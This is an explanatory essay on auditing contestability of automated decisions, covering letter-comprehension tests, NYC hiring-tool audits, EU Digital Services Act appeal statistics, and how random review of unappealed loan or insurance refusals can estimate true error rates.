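Checking that a refusal letter contains everything the law requires doesn't show whether people understand it. An auditor could test this by sending the letter to people like the deployer's real applicants and asking them what the deployer decided, which facts it relied on, whether those facts are true, how and when they can object, and what evidence they would send. These questions have right answers, unlike the question of whether the letter seems fair. If the letter links to further information, the auditor should record how many people open it without being told to.

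A better test would include mistakes. Each volunteer would get a set of payslips and loan statements, a copy of the lender's file and a refusal letter. For half of them, chosen at random, the file would contain an error that changed the decision. The auditor would then compare two rates:

J = P(objects | file wrong) − P(objects | file right),

counting an objection to a wrong file only if it identifies the error. If J is close to zero, the letter doesn't help people tell a good case from a bad one.

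J shouldn't be the only measure. Suppose letter A leads 60 per cent of people with wrong files to object, but also 55 per cent of those with correct files. For letter B, the rates are 40 and 5 per cent. J is 0.05 for A and 0.35 for B. If 5 of every 100 refused applicants have a wrong file, A leads to 3 justified objections and about 52 unjustified ones, while B leads to 2 justified objections and about 5 unjustified ones. Letter A uncovers more errors despite its lower J, but only if the lender has enough reviewers to read 55 objections properly.

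An auditor needs only about 93 people with wrong files for each letter to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 50 per cent in the share who catch an error. Who is in the sample matters more than its size. A sample of graduates who are comfortable online would miss the difficulties of people who read slowly, are new to the language or have never dealt with a credit bureau.

The volunteers would still be responding to an invented refusal, and sending false refusals to real applicants would be wrong. An auditor could partly make up for this by interviewing people whose files the lender has since corrected, and asking how they found the error and whether the letter helped.

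Asking the volunteers how fair the process felt would still be worthwhile. Yurrita and colleagues suggest aiming for people to see a system as fair when it is fair. The auditor could check this by comparing ratings from volunteers whose files were correct with ratings from those whose files were wrong. If both groups are equally satisfied, the lender can't rely on complaints to learn when something has gone wrong.

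## Appeal statistics and published audits of deployed systems

An auditor needs records from systems in use to learn how often real people object and how often they win, because experiments with invented refusals can't show either. A few laws now make deployers publish some of these records. New York City requires employers to publish audits of their hiring tools, and the European Union requires online platforms to publish how many moderation decisions people challenge and how many the platforms reverse.

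### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has barred employers in New York City from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

The audit compares a tool's results across groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. Dividing each by the higher rate gives an "impact ratio" of 1 for men and 0.8 for women. For tools that produce scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, though American regulators use 0.8 as a rule of thumb.

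None of this concerns whether a candidate can object. A tool could have an impact ratio of 1 for every group and still mistakenly reject hundreds of qualified people who have no way to get the mistake corrected. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a right to "opt out" by requesting another selection process, but *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) explains that employers don't have to provide one unless a different law requires it, for example because of a disability. Either way, opting out happens before the decision, so it can't help someone the tool has already rejected.

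About five months after the law took effect, 155 students working with Wright and colleagues looked for audits and notices on the websites of 391 employers. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13.

The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. It applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same tool but have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might have concluded that the law doesn't cover it, or might have commissioned an audit without publishing the results. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count only the employers that comply.

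Gerchick and colleagues searched until November 2024 and found 116 audits in 44 published reports. Of these audits, 53 per cent included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. The rules let auditors use "test data" when an employer has too few real records, and some auditors used scores from a random number generator. The rules also let auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that contains few or none of its own decisions. Cen and Alur had pointed out that the rules let the auditor decide how to access the tool and what evidence to collect.

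Missing data was a bigger problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose that in the earlier example another 20 applicants had not stated their sex. If all 20 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 40/120 and their impact ratio 0.67. If all 20 were women whom it advanced, the rate would be 60/120 and the ratio 1. In general, if the tool selected s of a group's n known applicants and x applicants are unknown, the group's true rate lies between

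s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x).

Gerchick and colleagues calculated these limits for the published audits and found that 70 per cent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If the missing applicants were spread across groups in the same proportions as the other applicants, the figure would fall to 28 per cent.

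The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mostly by responding to complaints. The New York State Comptroller reviewed this enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the department had checked 32 published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, which failed to route 75 per cent of them to the department, and this weakens enforcement that depends on complaints.

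Enforcement may become stricter. The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and asking them to demonstrate their tools. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff, a new research division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees. None of these steps changes what a hiring audit has to measure. If they succeed, employers will publish more selection rates, but the audits still won't show whether a candidate rejected by mistake could challenge the decision.

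### Challenges to content moderation in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act produces much more relevant records. When a platform removes a post or suspends an account, Article 17 requires it to give the user its reasons, disclose whether it used automation, and explain how to challenge the decision. Under Article 20, the user can complain to the platform for free, and the platform can't use software alone to decide the complaint. Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to an independent out-of-court body, although its decisions aren't binding. People who reported a post that the platform left up can use the same routes. The largest platforms must also pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they meet these duties, and publish the report. These audits are closer to an audit of contestability than anything New York requires.

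*Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (European Commission, 2026) reports that in the Digital Services Act's first two years, users appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms themselves, and the platforms reversed 30 per cent of them, almost 50 million. These reversals show that the channel works for many people.

The Commission's appeal figures don't show how often the platforms' classifiers are wrong, partly because the totals combine automated decisions with those made by staff. The Commission also doesn't give the total number of decisions that people could have appealed. Platforms submit their statements of reasons to a public database of billions of entries. If the total were 10 billion, for instance, users would have appealed 1.65 per cent of all decisions and got about 0.5 per cent of all decisions reversed.

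The out-of-court bodies deal with far fewer cases but describe them in more detail. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes about six social media platforms from April 2025 to March 2026. The centre received more than 24,000 disputes, about half of which it could accept, and made 10,285 decisions. It took 65 days on average. Where it could see the disputed content, it disagreed with the platform 59 per cent of the time, but the rate depended on the type of dispute:

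| What the user challenged | Decisions after seeing the content | Platform overruled |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension of an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Removal of the user's content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Refusal to remove content the user had reported | More than 2,100 | 63% |

Someone who has lost an account or a post is in a similar position to the refused loan applicant, but most of the cases behind the 59 per cent figure came from people who wanted the platform to take something down.

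Appeals Centre Europe found for the user by default in 7,378 cases, or 72 per cent of all decisions, because the platform never sent the content. If it counted those defaults as reversals, its reversal rate would be 88 per cent instead of 59. Both figures are valid, but an auditor who compared rates from bodies that count defaults differently would be comparing different things. Defaults were most common for suspended accounts. The centre says that platforms sometimes claimed they could not find the content, or sent the user's profile description instead.

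User Rights, another of these bodies, found that the platform's decision was unjustified in 84.4 per cent of the proceedings it concluded in 2025, but in 72.1 per cent of those where it examined the substance. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, also reports that TikTok handled the content as User Rights had recommended in nearly 90 per cent of cases, compared with about 13 per cent for Meta's platforms. Users got what they had asked for in 69 per cent of cases against TikTok and fewer than 7 per cent of those against Meta. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, which has an interest in platforms following its decisions, and the other bodies don't have comparable data. Still, a gap that large suggests winning a dispute with Meta often achieved very little.

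On 30 November 2026 the European Commission made a set of commitments by Meta legally binding. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that the company has four months to simplify how users report illegal content and contest moderation decisions. Users will be able to reach the reporting tool in two clicks, down from between 11 and 20. If contesting a decision becomes similarly easy, more people will probably do it, and the share who win could then rise or fall even if Meta's moderation stays as accurate as it was.

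### What a reversal rate leaves open

Suppose a lender refuses 100,000 people, 10 per cent of them appeal, and 80 per cent of those who appeal win. The 80 per cent success rate covers only the people who appealed, so it doesn't show that 80 per cent of all refusals were wrong. The lender could report the same results as 8,000 refusals reversed, or 8 per cent of the total.

Neither conclusion follows, because nobody has checked the other 90,000 refusals. If all of them were right, 8 per cent of the total were wrong. If all of them were wrong, the figure is 98 per cent. Let a be the share who appeal, w the share of appeals that succeed, and q the unknown share of wrong refusals among people who didn't appeal. The overall share of wrong refusals is

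W = aw + (1 − a)q,

which is 0.08 + 0.9q here. The appeal statistics give a and w but contain no information about q.

The value of q could be higher or lower than 80 per cent, depending on why people don't appeal. People with weak cases may not bother, which would make it lower. But people with good cases may also give up because they are ill, busy or unsure of the language, and the applicant whose file wrongly lists a debt-to-income ratio of 45 per cent may not appeal because she never sees the figure.

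The reversal rate can therefore be high even when a system is very accurate, if the few people it wrongly decides against all appeal, and low even when a system discourages all but the most stubborn from appealing. The rate also depends on how generous the reviewers are. Even the range from 8 to 98 per cent assumes that they decided every appeal correctly.

The remedy is to review some refusals that nobody appealed. The lender, or better an auditor, draws a random sample from the 90,000 and has each case decided again as carefully as if the person had appealed. For a margin of error m with 95 per cent confidence, the sample has to contain about

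n = (1.96(1 − a) / m)² · q(1 − q)

cases. Since q is unknown, the safe choice is q = 0.5, which gives the largest sample. A small pilot may justify a lower value.

| Margin of error for W | Cases needed if q could be anything | Cases needed if q is about 10% |
|---|---|---|
| ± 5 percentage points | 312 | 113 |
| ± 3 percentage points | 865 | 312 |
| ± 1 percentage point | 7,780 | 2,801 |

Suppose the auditor reviews 865 refusals and finds that 104, or 12 per cent, were wrong. W is then about 0.08 + 0.9 × 0.12, or 19 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 17 to 21. The review has narrowed the range for W from 90 percentage points to four. At an hour per case, it would take one person about half a year, a modest expense for a lender that handles 100,000 refusals. Comparing two groups of applicants with the same precision would take a sample of that size from each.

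The calculation assumes that the reviewers are right, which matters most when wrong refusals are rare. If reviewers miss a fifth of the wrong refusals and mark 5 per cent of the correct ones as wrong, a result of 12 per cent means that the true q is about 9 per cent. An auditor can estimate these error rates by having a second reviewer decide some cases independently and by adding a few cases with known answers. The auditor could also include some appeals that the lender rejected, without telling the reviewers which they are.

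A "wrong" refusal here has to mean one that the lender's own rules would not support on the correct facts, because no review can show whether the refused applicant would have repaid.

### Random reviews of insurance denials and credit files

Real figures from health insurance in the United States are almost the same as those in the loan example. Many older Americans have Medicare Advantage plans, which the government funds and private insurers run, and the insurer often has to approve a treatment in advance. KFF, a US health policy research organisation, calculated that these insurers fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 per cent of the denials, and the insurers at least partly overturned 81.7 per cent of the appealed denials. By the same arithmetic as in the loan example, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from about 10 to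 98 per cent.

The inspector general of the US health department had already done the kind of review that narrows such a range. For a 2022 report, staff and physicians examined a random sample of 250 requests that 15 of the largest insurers had denied during one week in June 2019. They found that 13 per cent had met Medicare's coverage rules, so the insurers should not have denied them on those grounds. That is far below the 82 per cent that the appeals might suggest, although the two sets of figures come from different years, and an appeal can succeed because the doctor sends a document that the insurer didn't have before. Still, 13 per cent of 3.2 million denials would be more than 400,000 a year.

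These figures don't show that algorithms made the wrong decisions. KFF's data don't distinguish automated denials from others. The inspector general traced many of the mistaken denials to insurers that applied stricter clinical criteria than Medicare's or asked for documents they didn't need. In a separate sample of refused payments, the causes included staff overlooking documents and software that hadn't been updated correctly.

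In a 2023 lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth, the plaintiffs treat a reversal rate as an error rate. They allege that nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, is wrong 90 per cent of the time. They base this on the claim that more than 90 per cent of appealed denials are reversed, but they also allege that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. If both figures are right, the share of all denials that are wrong could be anywhere from 0.18 to 99.98 per cent. UnitedHealth disputes that the program makes coverage decisions, so both its role and its error rate remain unproven.

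In lending, the best-known evidence concerns credit reports. For a study published in 2012, the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, recruited 1,001 people, without selecting for those who had complained, and helped them check their reports from the three national credit bureaus. About 26 per cent found and disputed at least one potentially important error, and 21 per cent got at least one report changed. The correction changed a credit score for 13 per cent, and for about 5 per cent it moved them into a better risk category, which could mean a cheaper loan.

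The study is old and doesn't show how many lenders refused people because of these errors. It also doesn't show that automation caused the errors, since the bureaus get their records from lenders, debt collectors and courts. It is more useful as a model for reviewing refusals that nobody appealed. Reviewers who had only the lender's file would miss an error like the applicant's 45 per cent. The FTC's helpers went through each report with the person it described, who knew which debts they had paid.

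Involving the applicants adds uncertainty, because some won't reply. If 30 per cent of the sample can't be reached and the auditor assumes nothing about them, the uncertainty about W grows by 27 percentage points, much more than the margin of error from sampling. An auditor with a limited budget should therefore spend it on tracing 865 people rather than writing to 5,000.

### The records an auditor needs

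A random review is possible only if the lender keeps a list of everyone it refused, including those who never complained. Auditors need other records to test the rest of the procedure, and existing laws provide for these unevenly.

| Record | What the auditor can learn from it | Who supplies it now |
|---|---|---|
| Notices sent | How many people could have appealed, and what they knew | Platforms, in the EU's public database; American lenders keep copies for 25 months |
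| Appeals by group | Whether some groups rarely appeal or rarely win | Platforms report complaints, but not by race or sex; New York's audits cover those groups, but not appeals |
| Time taken | Whether a remedy came too late to help | Platforms report median times for handling complaints |
| Reviewer's power | Whether the reviewer could reverse the decision and had the evidence to do so | Colorado will require such a reviewer from January 2027, but the law doesn't expressly require a record for each case |
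| Outcomes | How many challenges succeeded, and whether the deployer acted on them | Platforms report reversals and how many out-of-court decisions they carried out; Medicare Advantage insurers report approvals after appeal |
| Corrections to the model | Whether a successful challenge helped anyone else | Colorado's examples of records include version identifiers and changelogs, but don't link them to appeals |

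Europe's platforms come closest to supplying the whole list. Their reports used to vary so much that they were difficult to compare. A standard format has applied to data collected since July 2025, and the first reports in that format were due in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). Very large platforms have to report twice a year. Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* notes that the template breaks the data down by type of content, country and month. According to the Commission, the largest platforms must also describe the qualifications and language skills of their moderation teams. These descriptions don't show how long reviewers spend on a case.

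No comparable public reports exist for lenders or employers. Regulation B already requires lenders to keep much of the material they would need to produce them. They would also have to record the score, the model version, and what the reviewer saw, decided and changed. They should log unfinished appeals too. In the Reddit experiment, most people who got extra questions did not finish their appeals.

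All these records need a common case number. An auditor can calculate a reversal rate from monthly totals, but can't use them to follow one person from the notice to the remedy or to find others with the same problem. Suppose the applicant wins her appeal, and the lender discovers that the paid-off car loan was still on her file because one company had stopped sending updates to the credit bureau. With linked records, the lender could find everyone else it had refused on the basis of that company's data, including people who hadn't appealed, then correct their files and run the model again.
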